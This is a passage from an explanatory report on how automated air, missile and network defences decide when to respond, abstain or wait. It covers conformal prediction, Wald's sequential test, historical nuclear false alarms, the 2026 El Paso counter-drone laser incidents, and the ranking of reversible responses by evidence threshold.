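An automated defence can also use disagreement between decision programs to choose its response. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad (2026), in *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained one program to stop attacks and another to oppose disruptive actions that lack evidence. The system refers a case to a person if the two disagree strongly or a combined reliability score is low. On a benchmark of attacks on internet-connected devices, it had a false positive rate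 of 1.8%, compared with 8.4% to 11.2% for three earlier designs.

Its precision was 99.7%, but attacks made up about 86% of the test data, judging by that figure, its detection rate of 96.1% and its false positive rate. If one event in 1,000 were an attack, the same error rates would give a precision of about 5%. Models trained on the same data can also fail on the same inputs, much as two identity checks can fail together when they use the same datalink. Agreement between such models on an unfamiliar object is then weak evidence that they are right.

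### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a method with a mathematical guarantee for deciding when to abstain. For example, a missile battery's designer might use it, aiming to rule out the label "harmless" for at most 1% of harmless aircraft.

1. The designer collects 999 harmless aircraft that the classifier did not see in training.
2. The classifier gives each one a hostility score, and the designer sorts the scores from lowest to highest.
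3. The 990th score becomes the cut-off.
4. If a new aircraft scores above the cut-off, the system rules out "harmless".
5. The designer repeats the procedure with known hostile aircraft to decide when the system can rule out "hostile".

The system may respond only if it has ruled out "harmless" and not "hostile". If both labels remain, or neither does, it abstains.

If a new harmless aircraft comes from the same population as the other 999, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so it has at most a 1% chance of being among the ten highest. This guarantee holds even for a poor classifier, but a poor classifier leaves both labels in place more often.

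The guarantee limits the false positive rate, not the share of alarms that are false. At an airport with 500 flights a day, a 1% limit still allows the system to rule out "harmless" for about five harmless aircraft a day. A limit of 1 in 100,000 would require at least 99,999 harmless examples, so conformal prediction does not remove the difficulty of measuring very rare errors. Some versions of the method combine the hostile and harmless examples and guarantee only that the system keeps the correct label in, say, 99% of all cases. If one aircraft in 1,000 is hostile, such a system could meet its target even if it ruled out "hostile" for every hostile aircraft.

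The guarantee also assumes exchangeability, which means the new aircraft could have swapped places with any of the earlier ones without changing the probabilities. If the designer calibrates the two groups separately, as in the example, a change in the base rate alone does not break this assumption, but a change in how aircraft behave does. The limit on false positives no longer holds if friendly pilots start flying low and fast to avoid enemy fire, and the limit on missed attacks no longer holds if the enemy starts to imitate airliners.

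*KMM-CP* (2026) describes a correction for cases in which only the mix of inputs has changed. Suppose 10% of the designer's examples were low-flying aircraft, but 40% of the traffic at the new site flies low. The designer can multiply the weight of each low-flying example by four and the weight of every other example by two-thirds. This restores the guarantee if a low-flying aircraft is as likely to be hostile at the new site as before. The correction cannot help with a type of aircraft missing from the examples, because there is nothing to reweight.

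### How the guarantee holds up when conditions change

Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, tested what happens to the guarantee when conditions change suddenly. Lee trained classifiers on eight tasks from company supply chains, using records from before February 2020. The classifiers had to choose the right label for an order, sometimes from hundreds of options. Lee calibrated the method on records from the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested it on later ones. The labels that the method did not rule out were meant to include the correct one 90% of the time.

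The share fell to between 12% and 22% on three of the tasks, but was between 73% and 87% on four others and 99.9% on the last. In the worst cases, the sets of remaining labels became smaller as they became less accurate, so the classifiers looked more certain even though they were usually wrong. A system that abstained only when several labels remained would have been less likely to abstain as its errors increased.

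Standard tests for changed data detected a change in all eight tasks, including the one that was barely affected, so they were little help in telling the tasks apart. Switching off automatic response after every such warning would disable it in cases where it still worked, but a designer who learned to ignore the warnings would miss the failures.

Lee found that a classifier's dependence on its single most important feature was a more useful warning sign. Five of the eight classifiers drew more than 40% of their total feature importance from one feature. These were the three that failed badly and two that did not. Two of those three failed classifiers relied mainly on the sales document number, which is almost always new. The sign worked much less well for neural networks, and Lee regards the 40% limit as exploratory. Still, a designer can easily check for this dependence before deployment.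 A threat classifier that depends mostly on a missing IFF reply, for example, would deserve suspicion.

Lee also tried a correction that adjusts the cut-off as results come in. It raised the share of correct sets by 48 to 72 percentage points on the three failed tasks, but on one of them the sets then contained most of the 459 possible labels. With only two labels, "hostile" and "harmless", this would mean keeping both and passing nearly every case to a person. The correction also requires the right answers soon afterwards, and these are often unavailable to the operators of a missile battery. *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* (Siahkali, Verma and Gupta, 2026) proposes a method that works without new labelled examples. In tests on images, it reduced the loss of accuracy but left more labels in each set.

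Results for network defence look better, although the tests were easier. *FIRCE* (Barrett, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a conformal method with automatic retraining. The system rejects a verdict that looks unusual compared with past examples of the same class, and it retrains when the rejected verdicts suggest that traffic has changed. On traffic from ten household devices, including a new kind of attack, its accuracy was close to 100%, and it stayed above 99% when the training data came from other networks.

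Most of the attacks were floods of traffic, which are much easier to recognise than an intruder using a stolen password. Retraining also needs recent, correctly labelled traffic. If traffic from an unnoticed attack is labelled "harmless", the system could learn to accept it. One variant was sometimes too conservative to trigger any retraining.

### Abstentions that nobody handles

Abstaining moves work, often a lot of it, from the machine to people. In one of Yumlembam and colleagues' tests, with no deliberate change in conditions, a detector examined 310,000 files. Calibrating its scores reduced the number of wrong verdicts it accepted from 198 to 119, but also made it reject 8,155 more correct verdicts, about 100 for each accepted error avoided. In total, the detector abstained on about 26,300 files. One analyst checking 12 an hour, the alert rate in Erbacher's example, would need about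 2,200 hours to check them, more than a working year.

If the classifier abstains and nobody handles the case, the system's default decides the outcome. A default of holding fire lets an incoming missile through, while a default of firing may shoot down an airliner. The designer has to choose the default for each response and set a time limit, then test what happens when no one replies. The number of abstentions should also count as a performance measure, because a classifier can appear very accurate by passing all its difficult cases to a queue that nobody reads.

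Alert queues grow with the organisation. When Canale multiplied the simulated company's staff and traffic by ten, one version of the system could find 32% of attacks within a limit of ten false alarms a day, down from 62%. Setting thresholds in advance did not guarantee a manageable workload either, because the better detection methods exceeded the limit in two to four of seven simulated worlds when they used thresholds chosen on three others.

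When a long queue slows reviews, a team can justify lowering the confidence threshold somewhat so that the machine handles more alerts itself. In the server example, slower reviews lowered the threshold from 98% to 80%. But those figures are real probabilities, not raw scores. If the team lowered the threshold from 0.99 to 0.90 with the overconfident classifier in the calibration table, about a quarter of the added responses would be mistaken. If the queue is long because false alarms have surged, each alert is also less likely to be real than before, so the team should trust the same score less.

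A lower score threshold can be correct during a confirmed attack. If the share of alerts that are attacks rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the score needed for a 90% probability of an attack falls from 0.9989 to 0.988. The designer can calculate these thresholds beforehand, but a long queue of alerts is not evidence of more attacks.

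## Waiting for more evidence before responding

When an alarm falls short of the confidence threshold but evidence is still arriving, the system can postpone any irreversible response and check again, rather than dropping the case or handing it to a person. This is called delayed commitment. It prevents some false positives, but it also gives a real attacker more time.

### Wald's sequential test

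Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, set out the standard method for deciding when to stop looking. It works as follows:

1. Start with a running likelihood ratio of 1.
2. After each look, multiply the running ratio by the likelihood ratio of the result.
3. If the ratio reaches an upper bound, respond.
4. If it falls to a lower bound, dismiss the track.
5. Otherwise, look again.

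The bounds depend on two error rates that the designer is willing to accept. Let α be the share of harmless objects that may trigger a response, and β the share of real threats that the system may dismiss. Then

upper bound ≈ (1 − β) / α

lower bound ≈ β / (1 − α)

Any series of looks that reaches an upper bound of 1,000 is at least 1,000 times as probable for a threat as for a harmless object. If 99% of threats reach the bound, at most 0.099% of harmless objects can. The same reasoning gives the lower bound. The formulas are approximate because the ratio usually overshoots a bound.

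Suppose a battery looks at a track every two seconds. Each look classifies the track as a missile 95% of the time if it is a missile and 9.5% of the time if it is an aircraft, so a positive look is ten times as likely for a missile. Before any looks, the odds that the track is a missile are 1 to 4,556, based on the nine missiles and 41,000 sorties in the Iraq campaign.

| Positive looks in a row | Seconds elapsed | Running likelihood ratio | Probability of a missile |
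|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.02% |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 2% |
| 3 | 6 | 1,000 | 18% |
| 4 | 8 | 10,000 | 69% |
| 5 | 10 | 100,000 | 96% |

If the designer wants a 95% probability that the track is a missile before firing, the odds have to reach 19 to 1. That puts the upper bound for the running ratio at 19 × 4,556, or about 86,600, which the ratio passes on the fifth positive look. If the designer also accepts missing 1% of missiles, the lower bound is about 1/100. A negative look divides the ratio by about 18, so two negative looks at the start are enough to dismiss the track after four seconds.

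With these numbers, the battery needs about two and a half looks on average to dismiss an aircraft and about six to identify a missile. A test with a fixed number of looks would need nine, or 18 seconds, to meet the same error limits. *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor* (2025), which applies Wald's method to a physics instrument, cites a proof by Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz that no other test with the same error limits needs fewer observations on average. Individual cases can still take longer than the average, and a missile that gives one negative look early on needs eight looks, or 16 seconds.

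### Looks that share a fault

The calculation assumes that errors on successive looks are independent. Suppose instead that one aircraft in 500 has a fault that makes every look positive, such as a dead transponder when each look is an IFF query. Among 4,556 aircraft, about nine have the fault, and all nine would give five positive looks in a row. A missile would do so about 77% of the time, so the probability of a missile after five positive looks is about 8% instead of 96%. Further positive looks would lower this probability, because a missile occasionally gives a negative look and a faulty aircraft never does.

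A battery that ignored the shared fault would fire after ten seconds and be wrong more than nine times in ten. *On the Sequential Test and Distributed Detection* (2026) adds that when looks are not independent, a test with two fixed bounds is in general no longer the best test. The battery would do better to use the time to check a different sensor. If a positive look from a camera is 100 times more likely with a missile than without one, and the fault does not affect the camera, one such look would raise the probability of a missile from 8% to about 89%.

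### A six-second limit

If the battery has only six seconds, it gets three looks, and the probability that the track is a missile reaches only 18%, far below the 90% needed to justify firing at a track that may be an airliner. To reach 96% in three looks, each positive look would have to be about 46 times more likely if the track were a missile than if it were not. The battery could instead fit five looks into six seconds by looking every 1.2 seconds, but looks taken closer together are more likely to repeat the same error.

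Three looks may be enough during an attack. If three missiles arrive in an hour with 57 sorties, the starting odds that a contact is a missile are 1 to 19, and three positive looks raise the probability to 98%. The six-second limit is therefore much more dangerous on a quiet day than during a raid.

A deadline also changes which test is best. *Time-sensitive anytime-valid testing* (2026) examines tests designed to have the greatest chance of detecting an effect by a fixed time. For one standard problem, measuring an average through random noise, the best such test never gives a positive result before the deadline, because the calculation values all detections made in time equally. A ship's crew would rather know early enough to fire a second burst, so the designer has to give earlier detections more value in the calculation.

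### Waiting after an intrusion alert

Network defenders can often wait for hours before responding to an alert. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies", which set how long to wait. These policies are meant for networks with so few hackers that most alerts are false. The paper uses a stochastic dynamic programme, which models the response as a series of decisions under uncertainty, to find the waiting time with the lowest expected cost.

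Because that policy is hard to implement, the paper also derives a simpler "myopic" one. *The Configuration and Waiting Time Policies for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2008), which compares waiting with retuning the detector, describes a myopic policy as one that minimises cost in the current period and ignores later periods. In simulations, the myopic waiting policy behaved much like the optimal one and did better than common alternatives such as "m-strike" policies, which act after a set number of alerts. These results depend on how well the model describes real hackers and users.

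A simpler calculation shows when waiting is better than acting on the first alert. Let p be the probability that the user is an intruder, D the damage an intruder would do during the wait, F the harm of a mistaken suspension, and s the share of mistaken suspensions that waiting would prevent. Waiting is better when

p × D < (1 − p) × F × s

Suppose one user in 1,000 is an intruder, and each hour the detector raises an alert for half of intruders and 1% of honest users. After one alert, the chance that the user is an intruder is about 5%. The software then waits up to eight hours and suspends the account if the detector raises another alert. Only about 8% of the honest users would trigger a second alert in that time, while an intruder would trigger one after about two hours on average. If suspending an honest user costs $400, waiting is better than suspending the account after the first alert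 when an intruder does less than about $3,700 of damage an hour.

If one user in 100 were an intruder, the limit would fall to about $370 an hour. Acting at once is also better against software that can encrypt a whole server in minutes. If an honest employee's job sets off the same alert every hour, a second alert adds almost no evidence, so waiting for it would prevent few mistaken suspensions.

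### American false warnings in 1979 and 1980

Around 1980, the United States watched for missile attacks with satellites that detected the heat of rocket engines and radars that tracked the missiles. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this combination an important cross-check for ambiguous data. NORAD, the joint US-Canadian air defence command, analysed the data and sent its results to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. The Pentagon and SAC also received some data directly from the sensors.

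At four in the morning on 3 October 1979, William Odom, a military aide at the White House, joined an emergency conference call. One of three radars on the West Coast had reported, with "high confidence", a submarine-launched missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, Odom (1979) recalled wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. The Pentagon's duty officer decided against a higher alert because no second radar confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing. Hart and Goldwater attribute the warning to a rocket body falling out of orbit. However, in *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch*, written two days after the event, Odom (1979) reported that further investigation had made such an explanation look less probable.

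On 9 November, test data simulating a mass attack reached NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles. In an account for President Carter, attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defense Secretary Harold Brown wrote that officers at SAC and the Pentagon noticed anomalies within a minute because they had direct sensor data. The satellites and radars were working normally and had detected no attack. Brown wrote that officials judged the warning false in less than six minutes, while *November 9, 1979*, a short Air Force history, reports that NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that there was no attack.

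By then, ten fighters and the president's airborne command post had taken off, though the president was not aboard. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a memoir by Robert Gates, a former White House official, in which Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report an attack. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling Carter when Odom told him that other warning systems showed no launches. Gates was retelling Brzezinski's story, so the exact timing is uncertain.

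Sources also differ on how far the alert spread. Brown told Carter that no US nuclear forces had gone on higher alert, but *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes missile crews strapping themselves into their chairs. After four months of investigation, NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that tests could not reproduce the exact failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it, though the usual explanation is that someone loaded a training tape by mistake.

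The false warnings of 1980 came from a faulty chip in NORAD's communications equipment. To show that the lines were working, NORAD continuously sent out messages in the format of an attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip randomly changed some of the zeros to twos. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives this timeline for 3 June:

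| Minutes after the first false display | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | SAC's screen shows 2 missiles, then 200 |
| Less than 2 | SAC orders bomber crews to start their engines |
| 6 | SAC's screen shows 2,020 missiles |
| 12 | The Pentagon's screen shows 200 missiles |
| Shortly afterwards | A display shows 220 missiles that have all already landed |
| 32 | The emergency conference ends |
| 33 | SAC ends its alert |

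An officer who kept watching SAC's screen would have seen the apparent attack grow a thousandfold in six minutes. Each reading came through the same faulty chip, so the growing numbers were not new evidence of an attack. Hart and Goldwater report that the command posts recognised the error within minutes because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were seeing different attacks. NORAD's own screen received its data by another route and never showed any missiles.

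Engineers then changed the software to catch the error, but when the chip failed again on 6 June, the software did not catch it immediately. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, and the alert lasted 17 minutes. NORAD later stopped using the attack format for its test messages. SAC's duty officers had been under orders to alert the crews at any sign of attack. Now, under most conditions, they first had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO, judged that the November and June failures had been preventable but warned that no system could cover every exception.

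### The Soviet warning of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when a computer reported the launch of an American missile. Four more reports followed. According to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), which includes an interview with Petrov, the computer rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", but other operators watching for American missiles said they had registered none. Petrov told army headquarters that the system had malfunctioned. He was sure only after 23 minutes had passed without an explosion.

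Forden and colleagues think sunlight reflecting off high clouds above a missile base in Montana caused the alarm. That night the satellite, the base and the sun were almost in line. They present this explanation as an informed guess, but it fits with what the Soviet Union apparently did the next year, which was to assign another satellite to watch the bases from a different angle. If they are right, all five reports came from one satellite and had the same cause, so the later four added little evidence.

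Petrov's reasons differ between accounts. In Forden and colleagues' version, he reasoned that nobody starts a war with only five missiles. This reasoning is sound if a real attack would almost certainly involve hundreds of missiles, though an enemy who knew about it could begin with a few. Petrov told the BBC that the alert seemed suspiciously strong and clear, and put the odds of a real attack at 50-50. Forden, Podvig and Postol's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2001), a reprint with added notes, states that Petrov decided within five minutes, largely on a guess, and that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff.

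That last detail makes it less likely that Petrov alone prevented a war. The BBC article presents Soviet retaliation as almost certain if Petrov had confirmed the attack. But in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025), Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, says nobody would have launched on that information. He says several higher command centres would have assessed it, and the leadership would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before firing. Podvig's account of the procedure seems more reliable than an assumption about what the leaders would have done, but it is also untested, because they never had to make the decision.

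### Survivorship bias

Brown wrote after the November 1979 alarm that it gave "considerable reassurance", because people had caught the error in time. But judging safeguards by the record of nuclear false alarms introduces survivorship bias. If one of these alarms had started a nuclear war, there might be nobody left to review the record, so anyone who does review it will find that every alarm ended safely, whether because of excellent safeguards or luck. Patriot's mistakes, by contrast, killed three aircrew and led to inquiries that other designers can study.

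The record is also too short to prove much. Between January 1979 and June 1980, NORAD and the other command posts held 147 conferences about possible threats to North America, according to Hart and Goldwater. If each conference was an independent chance for people to make a disastrous mistake, 147 safe outcomes would still be compatible with a 2% chance of disaster each time. Only four warnings led to a more senior threat assessment, and four safe outcomes would be compatible with a 53% chance of disaster each time. Before June 1980, NORAD did not keep records of false messages caused by its own equipment, although its spokesmen thought there were two or three a year.

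Near misses also bias which officers are remembered as heroes. Petrov guessed correctly that the alarm was false, but an officer who used the same reasoning to dismiss a real attack would not be remembered that way. To judge the reasoning, a designer should estimate how often it would be right across both false alarms and real attacks.

Studying how each error came to light is more useful than counting safe outcomes. In June 1980, officers could dismiss the false displays quickly because the sensors had detected nothing. Eleven weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had launched four submarine missiles in an exercise, and one briefly appeared to threaten the United States. If the chip had failed that day, the sensors would have detected real launches, and checking them could have been a less effective way to identify the false ones. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security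 Archive, argued that such a coincidence, or a political crisis, could have led to a more dangerous reaction. The chance of such a coincidence is hard to estimate.

### When delay costs too much

In January 1995, Russian radars detected a Norwegian research rocket that looked like an American Trident missile launched from a submarine. Forden and colleagues report that Russian leaders tracked it for about ten minutes before ending the alert. A real Trident attack from the Atlantic could have destroyed Moscow less than ten minutes after the radars detected it, so the wait would have used up all the warning time. The leaders had partial reassurance from satellites that showed no launches from American land-based missile sites, but they had no satellite view of the submarines.

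A large attack can leave too little time for even a short check of each target. Suppose 40 drones approach from 15 kilometres away at 40 metres a second, and the defence has one camera, which needs ten seconds to examine each drone. Examining them all would take 400 seconds, but the drones would arrive in 375. The defence could examine the closest drones first, use more cameras, or accept weaker evidence during a confirmed attack.

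Attackers can also cause the delay. A missile that behaves like an aircraft for a single early look gains six seconds in the sequential test, enough to fly another two kilometres at the speed of sound. An intruder can work slowly enough to keep the running ratio between the two bounds, so the test reaches no decision. Jamming a second sensor can prevent confirmation. Designers can limit the harm by setting a maximum number of looks and deciding in advance what the system will do at that limit. Hart and Goldwater raised a related concern about June 1980, asking whether controllers could have dealt with a real attack while still searching for the source of false data.

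The value of a response may also fall gradually. Suppose an alert on a server has a 20% chance of being real. Isolating the server by mistake costs $10,000, and isolating it at once during a real attack saves $100,000. Acting immediately therefore causes an expected $8,000 of unnecessary harm. If the amount that isolation can save falls by $5,000 a minute, each minute of waiting costs an expected $1,000. Waiting for a definite answer is worthwhile only if it will arrive within eight minutes. The defender may not know, however, when an attacker will finish copying files. *Grab It Before It's Gone* (2025) studies this type of problem, in which the deadline is random.

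### Buying more time

A defence that detects an attack earlier can check it more times before it has to respond. A missile travelling at three times the speed of sound takes about 15 seconds to cover 15 kilometres and 29 seconds to cover 30. The Soviet Union built its warning satellites to gain time, hoping to extend its leaders' warning from 15 minutes to perhaps 30. However, early signals can be harder to interpret, and the 1983 false alarm came from one of these new satellites. Forden and colleagues infer that, to reduce false alarms, the satellites' designers had already given up detecting missiles during the first minute or so of flight.

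Protecting the target better reduces the expected loss from waiting. If good backups cut the possible loss on the server from $100,000 to $20,000, a 20% chance of attack means an expected loss of at most $4,000, less than the $8,000 of expected harm from acting at once. The software can then wait as long as it takes to get the answer. Limiting how many files an account can copy in an hour would also help, because the defender needs the theft to take longer than detection and response combined.

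Nuclear forces can wait for more evidence if their leaders are confident that enough weapons would survive to retaliate later. The Soviet procedure that Podvig describes allowed leaders to wait for proof of an attack because they did not have to fire first. The US Strategic Air Command similarly started its bombers' engines so that the aircraft could escape if the warning proved real. According to the National Security Archive, Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that safeguards weakened in the late 1970s once American war plans included launching missiles while an attack was under way.

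Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, argue that states are more likely to accept risky automation if they fear losing the ability to retaliate. But they think automation could also give leaders more time to decide, for example by processing warning data and transmitting orders faster. Leaders gain this time only if they use the minutes saved to check the warning instead of planning to respond sooner.

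## Choosing responses that can be undone

While a system waits for more evidence of a suspected attack, it can still respond in ways that staff can reverse. For example, it can limit how fast an account copies files, then lift the limit if the user turns out to be honest. A designer can rank the available responses from mildest to harshest and require stronger evidence for the harsher ones.

### How reversal changes the threshold

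Some of the harm of a mistaken response grows for as long as the response lasts, and the rest is permanent. Let c be the harm per hour, T the hours until someone reverses the response, and K the permanent harm. The harm of a mistake is then

F = c × T + K

In the earlier server example, a mistaken isolation cost $10,000 and a correct one prevented $100,000 of damage, so isolation was justified only if the chance of a real attack was at least 9%. Suppose the $10,000 came from four hours without the server at $2,500 an hour. If staff restored the server in 12 minutes, the mistake would cost $500 and the threshold would fall to 0.5%. If nobody noticed for a day, it would cost $60,000 and the threshold would rise to 37.5%. T has to include the time it takes to notice the mistake, which can be much longer than the time it takes to undo it. When a missile hits an airliner, almost all the harm is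 in K, and noticing the mistake sooner doesn't reduce it.

The existence of a milder response also raises the evidence that a harsher one needs. Let F₁ and M₁ be the harm that the milder response does by mistake and the harm it prevents when correct, and F₂ and M₂ the same for the harsher one. The harsher response is better when

p > (F₂ − F₁) / [(F₂ − F₁) + (M₂ − M₁)]

Suppose that slowing the server's outgoing traffic costs $50 if the alarm is false and prevents $60,000 of damage if the attack is real. Slowing the traffic is then worthwhile if the probability of a real attack is above about 0.1%. Isolating the server instead would add $9,950 to the cost of a false alarm but prevent only $40,000 more damage, so it is the better choice only if that probability is above about 20%. A designer who compares isolation only with doing nothing would set the threshold at 9% and isolate the server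 too often.

### Responses to an aircraft or drone

The last column of this table suggests a starting point, which a designer would adjust to the site.

| Response | Harm if the object is harmless | Time to reverse | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch | A few minutes of an operator's attention | None needed | Any detection |
| Warn by radio or siren | A diverted flight, or a town running to its shelters | Minutes | A track that persists over several looks |
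| Track with a weapon's radar | A pilot may fear an attack and shoot first | Seconds, if nobody has reacted | A persistent track that also fails a context check |
| Jam | A crashed drone, and lost signals for others nearby | Seconds for the signal, never for a crash | A second sensor that shows a drone, and no crewed aircraft nearby |
| Destroy | Deaths, falling debris, lost ammunition | Never | A probability above the harm threshold, based on checks that do not share a fault |

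Some intermediate responses are less reversible than they look. In 2003, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery because its radar was aimed at the aircraft. Jamming can disorient a drone so that it flies into another aircraft or falls on someone, according to ABC News' *FAA shutdown of El Paso airspace triggered by dispute* (2026). A laser beam that misses its target keeps travelling and can endanger aircraft beyond it.

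But destroying a target sometimes does little harm. Israel's Iron Dome system fires interceptors at rockets and shells. In March 2018 it reacted to machine-gun fire from Gaza, and Israeli media reported about 20 launches. On 5 August 2026, the Israeli military launched an interceptor at a projectile its own forces had fired in southern Lebanon. It reported no injuries, according to NEWSru.co.il's *В Западной Галилее активирована система противоракетной обороны "Железный купол"* (2026). NEWSru.co.il reported another launch at Israeli fire a week later.

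The mistakes continued into the autumn. On 2 September, a military spokeswoman wrote in a post carried by LBCI's *الجيش الإسرائيلي* (2026) that several interceptors had apparently been launched at a nonexistent target. Three days later, the military mistakenly launched an interceptor in response to Israeli gunfire in Gaza, Fabian (2026) reported in *IDF says it mistakenly launched interceptor missile in response to Israeli gunfire*. By 15 October, Fabian was referring to several such incidents in recent weeks. It is unclear from the military's brief statements whether an operator approved each launch.

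A low threshold can make sense for such a system. If an interceptor costs $50,000 and stopping a rocket prevents an average of $1 million of harm, firing is justified above a probability of about 5%, which allows about 20 wasted interceptors for each rocket stopped. But that calculation assumes that the launcher has interceptors to spare and that there is nothing else in the sky for them to hit. According to Hawley, the Patriot interceptor that hit an F/A-18 in 2003 had also been fired at a target that did not exist.

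The ranking of responses by harm can also change from site to site. The interceptor launches of 5 August and 15 October set off no sirens, and on 15 October the military explained that there was no threat to Israeli civilians. If sirens had sent a city to its shelters, the warning could easily have done more harm than the wasted missile. A designer should therefore rank responses by their estimated harm at each site and set a separate threshold for each response.

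### El Paso

Late on 10 February 2026, the FAA ordered a ten-day closure of the airspace around El Paso, Texas, but lifted it after nearly eight hours. The closure extended ten miles in every direction and up to 17,999 feet, according to TWZ's *Claims Swirl Around Government's Response To Cartel Drone Threat* (2026). An army spokesman at neighbouring Fort Bliss told TWZ that the base was as surprised as anyone. Boise State Public Radio's *El Paso airspace closure due to use of U.S. military anti-drone technology* (2026) reported that, according to the city's mayor, medical evacuation flights had to divert to Las Cruces, about 45 miles away.

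A hearing transcript from the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) partly explains the closure. Senator Jack Reed said that it came after US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) used a Pentagon laser before the Pentagon had finished coordinating with the FAA. Mark Ditlevson, a senior Pentagon official, did not dispute this use of the laser, but replied that the law required the Pentagon to coordinate with the FAA, not to obtain its approval, and that the two had shared technical data for more than 14 months.

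Senator Duckworth's office responded in a letter (2026) that the same law requires the two agencies to assess the risk to the airspace before using such a weapon. According to the letter, the FAA said the Pentagon had not provided the data for that assessment, and the FAA's head told a closed briefing that the operation "was not well coordinated". Ditlevson denied that coordination had failed. Whichever agency was more at fault, that denial is hard to accept, because the FAA closed a city's airspace.

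The identity of the target is much less certain. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy publicly attributed the closure to an incursion by a Mexican cartel's drone. An unnamed official told NPR that CBP had fired at a suspected drone that now appeared to be a mylar party balloon. Two unnamed sources told ABC News that the laser had brought down an object, and one of them called it a balloon. *U.S. military used laser to take down Border Protection drone, lawmakers say* (2026), an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, instead states that the laser hit nothing. TWZ relays a CBS News report in which one official said the defences had disabled at least one cartel drone, but it is unclear when. The balloon explanation is plausible, but it rests on anonymous accounts, and there may have been more than one target.

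If the target was a balloon, destroying it did almost no harm. Nearly all the harm came from the closure, which happened because there was no agreement on how to fire the laser safely. A designer who counted only the value of the target in F would have missed that harm. The FAA reversed the closure within hours, but patients on diverted flights could not recover the time they had lost.

On 26 February, soldiers used a laser to shoot down a CBP drone near Fort Hancock, about 50 miles from El Paso. The agencies acknowledged stopping a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, and members of Congress identified its owner. CBP had launched it without notifying the military's border task force, according to DefenseScoop's *Senators criticize agencies over dual counter-drone incidents in Texas* (2026). The soldiers correctly identified the object as a drone but mistook it for a hostile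 one, so a sensor better at telling drones from balloons would not have helped. A shared list of friendly flights would have helped only if CBP had reported the flight. The accounts describe people, not automated systems, choosing to fire in both incidents.

In March, officials tested the army's laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Defence officials told DefenseScoop that its automated safety shut-off worked and that the beam did no damage to civilian aircraft. In April, the FAA (2026) announced that the system did not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft. This finding does not address how often crews will aim at the wrong object. The FAA and the Pentagon signed a safety agreement, but their statement did not specify the precautions, according to WTOP News' *FAA says proper use of anti-drone lasers that prompted Texas airspace closures* (2026). In June, a House committee backed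 amendments requiring the Pentagon to report on its coordination with the other agencies (Lopez, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report*, 2026).

The military used the laser again on 25 and 26 August, against three drones in the Rio Grande Valley (Corpi, 2026, *U.S. military uses laser to disable 3 drones along Texas-Mexico border*). Within two weeks it had brought down 11. Military officials told CBS News that drone activity in the area had fallen by about 75% and that they now coordinated regularly with the FAA (*Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon*, 2026). Two weeks is a short period and smugglers may have moved elsewhere, though the fall may be real. Even if all 11 targets were hostile, 11 correct identifications are compatible with an error rate of up to 24%.

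### Responses on a network

| Response | Harm if the activity is harmless | Time to reverse | Evidence to require |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Storage, and some of an analyst's time | None needed | Any unusual event |
| Slow an account or connection | Delayed work | Seconds | One plausible alert |
| Isolate one machine | One person's lost work, or an entire service if the machine is a server | Minutes, once someone notices | A probability above the threshold, and no approved work that explains the activity |
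| Revoke all credentials | Nobody can log in, and automated jobs fail | Hours to days | Confirmed theft of many credentials, and approval from two people |
| Strike back | Damage to a stranger's computers, and possible retaliation | Never | No alert is strong enough for an automatic response |

The argument for automating the middle rungs is that attackers move quickly. *BlueSTAR* (Boboila, Cadet and colleagues, 2026) cites an average of 29 minutes between an intruder's first access and the move to a second machine, and a fastest time of 27 seconds. An analyst might approve an isolation in 29 minutes, but not in 27 seconds. Mistakes will still be routine. Canale's simulated company had about two mistaken automatic responses a day, which is tolerable only if staff can find and undo them quickly.

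Boboila and colleagues distinguish temporary actions, such as isolating a machine or blocking network logins, from permanent ones, such as revoking a credential or deleting an account. Even changing a password can be hard to undo. The password of the main administrator account in a Windows network may be stored in scheduled tasks and service settings on many machines, and there is no reliable way to list them all. A reset could break those services in the middle of an attack, and staff need the same account to repair the network. Boboila and colleagues conclude that software should only restrict the account and pass the problem to an operator.

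Mild responses can also fail. In one staged attack, an intruder kept returning with the same stolen credential. BlueSTAR's rule-based component ended the intruder's session each time and would have kept doing so indefinitely. A language model with a record of the earlier attempts escalated to restricting the credential. A system that can escalate needs such a record because the failure of a mild response is evidence about the attack, though it is weak evidence if an honest employee would also log straight back in.

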